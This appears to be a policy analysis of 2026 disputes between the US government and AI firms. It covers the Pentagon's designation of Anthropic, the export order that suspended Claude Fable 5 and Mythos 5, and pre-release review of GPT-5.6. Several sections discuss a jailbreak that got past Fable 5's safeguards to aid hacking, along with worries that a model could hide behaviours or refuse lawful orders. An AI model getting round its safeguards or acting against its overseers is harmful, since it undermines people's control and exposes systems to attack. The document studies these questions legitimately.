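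The courts conflict on the constitutional questions, and neither binds the other. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the two. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only a procurement exclusion. Judge Lin was also reviewing the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's directive, in which the two men insulted the company's politics at length. But the underlying events and much of the department's reasoning were the same in both cases, so I would not call the two findings compatible.

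Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case before the same three judges or the full court. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also objects that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

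The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

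### The government's case, tested

A commander planning an operation has to know whether the tools will work. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, and Amodei has described the result as a model with an "identity, character, values, and personality". Such a model may decline a lawful order, and nobody can reliably predict every order it would decline. A better contract would not remove this risk, because it would not change what the model learned in training.

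The department also had reason to worry about Anthropic's leaders. According to Michael, they told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Even if such calls were rare, an officer could not sensibly make a plan that depended on one. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who set the terms of war should answer to voters.

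Testing offers only partial reassurance. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers at the California hearing on 30 July called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them. They had a point, because a test shows how a model responds to the prompts testers try, but a hidden behaviour might appear only in a situation nobody thought to simulate.

This is a good reason to be careful with any frontier model, but it doesn't explain well why the government excluded only Anthropic, since it conceded that rival models are just as opaque. Other providers also train their models to refuse some requests. The majority's reading of "manipulate" would let an agency designate any of them if it found exclusion necessary, leaving the agency head's restraint as their main protection.

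The evidence that Claude had failed the government was weak. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial model. Claude Gov, the national security version, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two red lines were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use of its tools in the operation abroad.

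The government's positions in the two cases are also hard to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on the ground that Anthropic had refused an essential contract term. In California, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, a danger that existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that was the real fear, it would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the term on 27 February. Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal makes much more sense if officials mainly wanted the term than if they thought they were dealing with a saboteur.

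The claim that Hegseth urgently needed to exclude Anthropic before hearing its response has a similar problem, because his department gave itself 180 days to remove the product. The government could justify the phase-out by arguing that it can stop new purchases overnight but needs time to take software out of working systems. That would not explain why officials who had been negotiating since the autumn could not give notice first. And if a later, unsuccessful objection cures the lack of notice, as the D.C. Circuit held, agencies have little reason to give notice on time.

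Anthropic's case also has gaps. Its evidence about deployed models came from its own executives, and although nobody challenged it, that is weaker support than a technical inspection would give. The evidence also concerns only the version already installed. The department controls when it installs the next one, but refusing new versions would leave it with an ageing model, so the majority's remark about amber is a fair answer to the kill-switch argument. The company's speech is also hard to separate from its bargaining. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei both contributed to a debate about AI and rejected the department's terms.

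Both courts accept that the department may choose a provider that agrees to all lawful uses. The department's reasons easily support that choice, but they are less convincing as support for a designation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another provider, so it could have stopped using Anthropic without designating the company.

The best remaining argument for the designation is that the department could not stop subcontractors from using Claude simply by declining to buy it. Judge Lin answered that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has barred. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf items, which might include standard versions of Claude. The department may therefore have needed a stronger power to keep subcontractors from using them, although Michael did not give this reason in the memorandum.

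### Who lost access

The exclusion covers the Department of Defense and its contractors, but contractors are covered only in their work for the department. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported after the April order that the label blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. For example, a manufacturer may not use Claude to write software for a missile it is building for the department, but may still use it to design a civilian airliner.

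Hegseth's post had threatened a much wider ban, on all commercial activity with Anthropic. The Justice Department did not defend that ban, and its lawyers conceded that no statute supported it. They said the section 3252 designation excluded the company, as contractor or subcontractor, from "procurements involving national security systems". These concessions came slowly. At the first California hearing, government counsel refused to agree to an injunction against the wider ban and said the department would "take action as needed". Hegseth had not withdrawn the post by the August judgment.

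Civilian agencies lost access to Claude fastest. On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Department of Veterans Affairs followed on 3 March, and Homeland Security's leaders called for firewall blocks. The president's order remained enforceable for 27 days, until the injunction of 26 March. This is only roughly how long agencies went without Claude, because some took days to comply and the injunction did not require any of them to restore access. By mid-April, according to press reports in the court record, NASA was deploying Mythos and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

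The designation did not cut off ordinary customers in the United States or abroad. A separate export-control order later took two Anthropic models offline.

Defence users still lack access to Claude, but the designation probably caused only part of that loss. Hegseth's January policy required a clause that Anthropic would not sign, so the department would most likely have moved to other providers anyway. But the designation itself cut off many contractors, who could have kept using Claude in their defence work if the department had merely let its own agreement end.

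### What contractors make of it

Companies reacted to the posts before they knew what the law required. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the government's actions. Law firms advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with the company. One of Anthropic's partners, which had a multi-million-dollar contract with the company, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and of members who would have to re-engineer products that use Claude.

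Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In response, the government cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Neither side's evidence establishes how much revenue the full set would have cost Anthropic, because the injunction stopped most of the measures within a month. In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

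The technology industry worries more about the precedent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The association backed Anthropic in court, and its members have an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers, but its reading of the ruling is close to Henderson's. A company that sells software to the department can no longer assume that the contract is all it could lose in an honest disagreement over terms.

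That may affect companies' public statements as well as their contracts. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. The majority held that Anthropic's advocacy did not cause its exclusion, but cautious general counsel will notice that Michael's memorandum listed the company's press statements among its reasons.

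Contractors also have to decide how widely to remove Claude. A large firm may struggle to prove that staff used Claude only on civilian projects, especially when the model is built into shared tools. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise companies to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that stops entirely will take Claude away from employees whose work the designation does not cover.

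## The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By that night, no customer anywhere could use either model. The Pentagon's designation, by contrast, did not affect Anthropic's ordinary customers.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards against its use in hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order took it offline. A withdrawal is easier to measure than a late launch because customers already had the model, so nobody has to guess when they would otherwise have received it.

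### Officials and the Mythos partner list

The argument over access began two months earlier. On 7 April Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because its ability to find and exploit software flaws could endanger critical infrastructure, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to repair their own software before attackers had anything comparable. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) counts 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms. Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

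In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, but the White House told the company it was opposed, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It objected on grounds of security and computing capacity. David Sacks, who advises the administration on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. They worried that the expansion would affect the government's own use of the model, which the National Security Agency (NSA) already had. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The capacity objection was about protecting the government's access as a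 large customer, not about the model's danger.

The objection delayed the expansion but did not stop it. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the company then told officials it had added about 50 more. The new partners joined in early June, so an organisation on the April list may have waited up to five weeks. The exact delay is unknown because Anthropic had announced no date for the April plan.

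One of the new partners was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Officials suspected SK Telecom of ties to China, which it denied. Anthropic cut off its access at the government's request, but the episode damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. The Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. At least one agency therefore wanted controls before Amazon reported the flaw in Fable's safeguards that officials later gave as their reason for imposing them.

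### How export control reaches a hosted model

Because a hosted model never leaves the provider's servers, the Commerce Department relied on two legal devices to control access to it.

The first is the "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send privately to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. The bureau usually controls exports through published rules, but a requirement imposed by letter takes effect without public consultation. The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve these letters. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee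 in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter to Anthropic, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The second legal mechanism is the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Sharing controlled source code with a Canadian engineer in Seattle therefore counts as an export to Canada if the engineer is on a temporary work visa, but not if the engineer has a green card.

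Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text of his letter in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation, section 744.22(b), lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Press reports disagree on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions.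 Bloomberg found none in the letter, while Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), found the concern described in that headline. Both readings are fair because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but gave no facts to support it.

These powers probably do not cover a customer who types a question into Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be controlling. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would reach only Anthropic's own foreign employees. Certain answers might also qualify, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could meet that definition.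 The order restricted access to the running model, which is the hardest of the three to fit under the law.

Commerce had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluding that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found those opinions still posted on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

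The government's best reply is that users might copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a rival model on its answers. Giving them access would then be close to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is good, but Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese laboratories suggest that distillation is a threat in practice as well as in theory.

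The order's reach is harder to defend, because it used a regulation about military intelligence in a handful of countries to ban Canadians, Japanese and everyone else. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian developers lost access, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the order a week later, leaving a judge little time to rule on it.

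### The evening of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the company's account, they telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not meet the deadline.

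Later accounts differ on how quickly access ended. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the Commerce Department's directive gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The think tank R Street says both models were offline "by midnight", while Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the suspension to the day after the order.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company later explained that the order took effect immediately, so the 90 minutes must refer to the earlier telephone call. The outage tracker IsDown kept a copy of Anthropic's suspension notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), with a time of 00:50 on 13 June. If that is Universal Time, the notice went up at 8:50 p.m. in Washington. Axios reported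 that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Access therefore ended between three and a half and five hours after the letter arrived. By then it was already 13 June in London, which probably explains why Chatham House gives that date. Some products built on Fable 5 took slightly longer to stop using it. The workplace software company Notion disabled the model at 11:04 p.m. Eastern Time and moved its customers' automated agents to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

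### Why Americans lost access too

The order permitted Anthropic to keep serving US citizens and permanent residents, but the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address or a payment card roughly indicates where customers are, but it is weak evidence of their citizenship. A filter based on location would wrongly admit a French student in Boston and block an American consultant in Paris.

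Business customers made it harder to comply selectively. A company may have thousands of employees using the model, or may build it into a product for people who never deal with Anthropic directly, as Notion did with Fable 5. To obey the order selectively, Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality from each of these users that same evening, under threat of prosecution, so it shut off access for everyone.

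Officials could have limited the order to China, Russia and a few other countries, but Anthropic already blocked access from adversary countries. Determined users get around such blocks with false accounts and proxy services, and a foreign intelligence officer is more likely to do so than an ordinary foreign user. A provider that cannot tell which users are foreign cannot reliably identify intelligence officers either. Only a complete shutdown would have dealt with the danger Lutnick described, but the export powers he cited would not let him forbid Americans to use an American product at home. The order still led to a complete shutdown because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality.

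Under a second order, Americans might keep their access if providers could check users' nationality, but they would then have to identify themselves to use a chatbot. Since the first order, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need their own controls to check the nationality of people who use AI.

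### The days lost

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched both models | The public (Fable 5); approved partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. ET | Commerce's order arrived and took effect | US citizens and permanent residents, legally |
| 12 June, by about 10 p.m. ET | Anthropic suspended both models | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted listed organisations for Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions (Mythos 5 only) |
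| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the controls | No licence needed for anyone, but Fable 5 still offline |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public, worldwide (Fable 5) |

The letter of 26 June exempted the organisations on an attached list, those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the text in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in the letter and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

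| Group | Days without Fable 5 | Days without Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| US firms on the list of 26 June | 19 | 14 to 18 |
| Other US firms | 19 | More than 18, if they had it before |
| Foreign firms | 19 | More than 18, if they had it before |
| Foreign staff of US firms | 19 | The same as their employer |
| Anthropic's own foreign staff | 18 | 14 |

These figures count from the evening of 12 June. The U.S. Senate letter (2026) that five senators sent to the administration on 3 August describes an eighteen-day episode, which is how long the controls lasted. Fable 5's users waited one more day for Anthropic to switch the model back on. The figure for Mythos 5 is a range because organisations were approved before they had access. Anthropic was still setting up their access on 26 June and had finished for at least some of them by 30 June. The figures for Anthropic's foreign staff measure only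 how long the law barred them.

Foreign partners in Project Glasswing, and American ones missing from the list, had no clear date for regaining access to Mythos 5. They needed no licence after 30 June, but Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government to expand their access. The government therefore still had a say over who got the model after the legal restriction ended. The 19-day figure for Fable 5 may also understate the outage for customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because Anthropic promised only to restore those services "as quickly as possible".

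The Fable 5 column is nearly uniform, although the groups lost access for different reasons. The order barred foreign firms and foreign staff. American users lost the same 19 days only because Anthropic had no working nationality check to separate them from the others. HSF Kramer points out that Americans who kept their access might still not have been allowed to share the tool with foreign colleagues.

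The order affected most people less than a full shutdown would have, because all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. The loss was more serious for organisations that had been using Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems, because no public model matched it as a defensive tool.

### What officials feared and what Anthropic answered

Officials feared that this jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, would open up hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for the public. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as writing that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks's account, as summarised by Fortune (2026), the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, he refused, and the government reluctantly issued the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would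 have happened if Anthropic had paused access and taken the report seriously.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It let users get one kind of help that the safeguards should have blocked, which was finding a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and no tester had found one for Fable 5, although government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. Anthropic also argued that no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule requiring recalls over minor ones would stop every new release in the industry.

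Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. However, Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and many security professionals want these tools for their own work.

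On 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration that identified minor flaws. On 30 June, it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is closer to what officials feared. The company reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government published no results of its own.

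Whether officials had cleared the launch is also in dispute. Anthropic told Axios that it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable 5 (*They screwed us*, 2026). Two days earlier, a source close to the company had told Axios only that it notified the government several times and heard no objection. That is weaker than approval, because officials may have had no process for objecting. Executive Order 14409 had created a testing arrangement on paper a week before Fable 5 launched, but the arrangement was not yet in place.

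The jailbreak does not fully explain the order, because it concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, while the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to selected partners. The dispute over the partner list explains the inclusion of Mythos 5 much better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the order came partly from suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The way the controls ended also supports this explanation, because Mythos 5 came back first, despite being less protected, and went to American organisations that the government had approved.

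### What changed before the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and the talks produced a new misuse classifier and a set of promises. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the restored model was slightly less useful to customers than the original.

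Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

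On 30 June Lutnick announced that the bureau had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the two models and was withdrawing the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say how much the decision depended on the new classifier and how much on the promises. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones, the classifier is unlikely to have been what made the model safe enough to release. However, this is Anthropic's paraphrase, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

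### A fast power without a published standard

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government had some legal basis for acting. He calls the framework "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's designation. But he objects that the government could switch off a leading product worldwide with a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". He wants Congress to decide whether frontier models need licences and, if they do, to set standards and a defined process.

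The case for acting fast is that customers lose a model for some days if officials overreact, but if officials wait and the danger is real, attackers may use the model to break into systems. Switching it off later can't undo those break-ins. An export lawyer argues in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later." Testing before launch doesn't remove the need for this power, because even a thousand testers cannot reproduce what happens once a model is open to everyone, as the host observes in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026).

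R Street doubts that export control can work on software, because enforcement depends on physical goods with serial numbers. That objection holds for weights that anyone can download, but a hosted model is much easier to control than a shipment of chips, as the events of 12 June showed.

The government needs some way to stop a hosted model quickly, and Anthropic agrees. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky. But urgency justifies stopping the models on the evening of 12 June much better than it justifies the eighteen days that followed. If the government stops a model before judging the merits, somebody must then judge them by a known test. Lutnick's letter, which applied "until further notice", explained how to apply for a licence but gave no facts, so Anthropic could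 not know what it had to prove. Commerce's spokesman presented the partial return after two weeks as evidence of diligence, but two weeks was slow for a safety check on one reported technique, even if it was quick for a negotiation.

Officials had a rough standard in mind. One told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This position is coherent, because if a model is dangerous enough, even a minor jailbreak is worrying, since it suggests that worse ones exist. It would also counter the suspicion that the government singled out Anthropic out of spite, a suspicion that Defense Secretary Hegseth encouraged by celebrating the order. But an anonymous remark to a reporter is not binding, and it doesn't specify how good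 a provider's safeguards must be.

Members of Congress from both parties asked for that information. Four of them wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the controls (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In August, the five senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real but asked for notice, deadlines and a way to appeal. They warned that customers who cannot predict access to American models will turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. The worry is reasonable, but the rise is weak evidence for it because share prices move for many reasons.

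With a published test, Commerce could still stop a model within hours. It would then have to give the company its evidence within a few days and lift the order by a fixed date unless the evidence met the test. The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting could be a starting point, but a company under investigation should not write the final version.

Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models, but that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When asked how the government could make the next company submit its model for an officially voluntary review, he replied that providers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

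## Government review before release, from GPT-5.6 onward

The export-control order of 12 June withdrew models that people were already using. On 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, under which officials would examine the most dangerous models before any customer had them. The agencies were still working out the details when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 at the end of June, so the White House improvised a process for that release.

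### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework, according to the Federal Register.

The benchmark is a secret set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The agencies also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Hacking ability is the only criterion in the order, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

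Under the framework, a provider can ask whether a model still in development will count as covered. If it will, the provider can give officials access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its secrets. The provider and the government then choose trusted partners to get the model early, partly so the partners can use it to defend critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* shortens this to "30 days before release", which makes the process sound quicker than it may be, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access. A provider that used all 30 days and then gave its partners two weeks would release the model to the public 44 days after handing it to the government. The process would add less than 44 days if the provider's engineers needed some of that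 time for their own safety work anyway.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A provider may therefore refuse to take part. But the order's closing provisions state that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a provider could not rely on the order in court if officials took longer than 30 days.

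A much stricter earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web, and the White House scrapped it in May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) places both notable differences between the May draft and the signed order in this section.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for officials for about a month before its launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

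The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request had no announced legal basis, but Anthropic's two newest models were still offline, and OpenAI could guess that refusing might have similar consequences.

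A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, referring to the Anthropic model that had alarmed them in April. OpenAI's figures partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found flaws and some building blocks for an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own.

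The limited preview began on Friday 26 June with around 20 companies. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which may mean only that officials received a list. However, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) cites the company as saying that the government had to clear customers before they got access. Axios also reported that the government had approved the participants. It seems more likely that the government approved the companies and that OpenAI described this diplomatically.

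OpenAI said in the same announcement that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and foreign partners. It said it was cooperating because it thought this was the fastest way to a broad release.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would launch the models publicly that Thursday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July cited a source who said the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies".

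OpenAI had publicly said that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and against its own preference, so that account is a poor description of what happened, though it may be correct about the law.

GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began on 26 June. If OpenAI would otherwise have opened the models to everyone on 26 June, ordinary customers waited those 13 days. The 20 or so preview companies did not wait. OpenAI expected to add more companies in the second week, and any it added waited less time than the public.

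The government's request may not have caused the whole 13-day delay, because OpenAI might have held the model back from most customers for a few days anyway. OpenAI also justified "a phased release" by saying that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It wanted to learn during the preview how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work, and outside testers were still attacking those safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

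Thirteen days is a rough estimate, and it could also be too low, because talks with officials had been under way for weeks and might have pushed back an earlier target. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) describes a launch postponed in June while officials reviewed security risks, but gives no original date before 26 June.

### The framework finished in August

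The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, the White House announced that it had completed the framework but declined to disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be secret. Asked about this, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

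Most public information about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that day, the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Customers can use a closed-source model only through the provider or its partners, while anyone can download the weights of an open model. Axios' sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". The second phrase could include much more than hacking, so officials may have widened the order's criterion.

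Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more useful, because safeguards change late in development and an early version may behave quite differently. It also makes delay more likely. Officials could test an early version while the provider's engineers kept working on it, but when a model is nearly finished, the review may be the only step left before release.

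During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to be the provider's own staff. If Nolan is right, a review would also delay the provider's internal use of the model, and that delay would not be visible in launch dates.

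The exemption for open models is the most debatable part of the vetting plan. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported it the day after the meeting, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption spares smaller developers a process they may lack the staff for. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so checking one before release matters more than checking a hosted model, which the provider can switch off. The exemption also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American review would hardly reach them.

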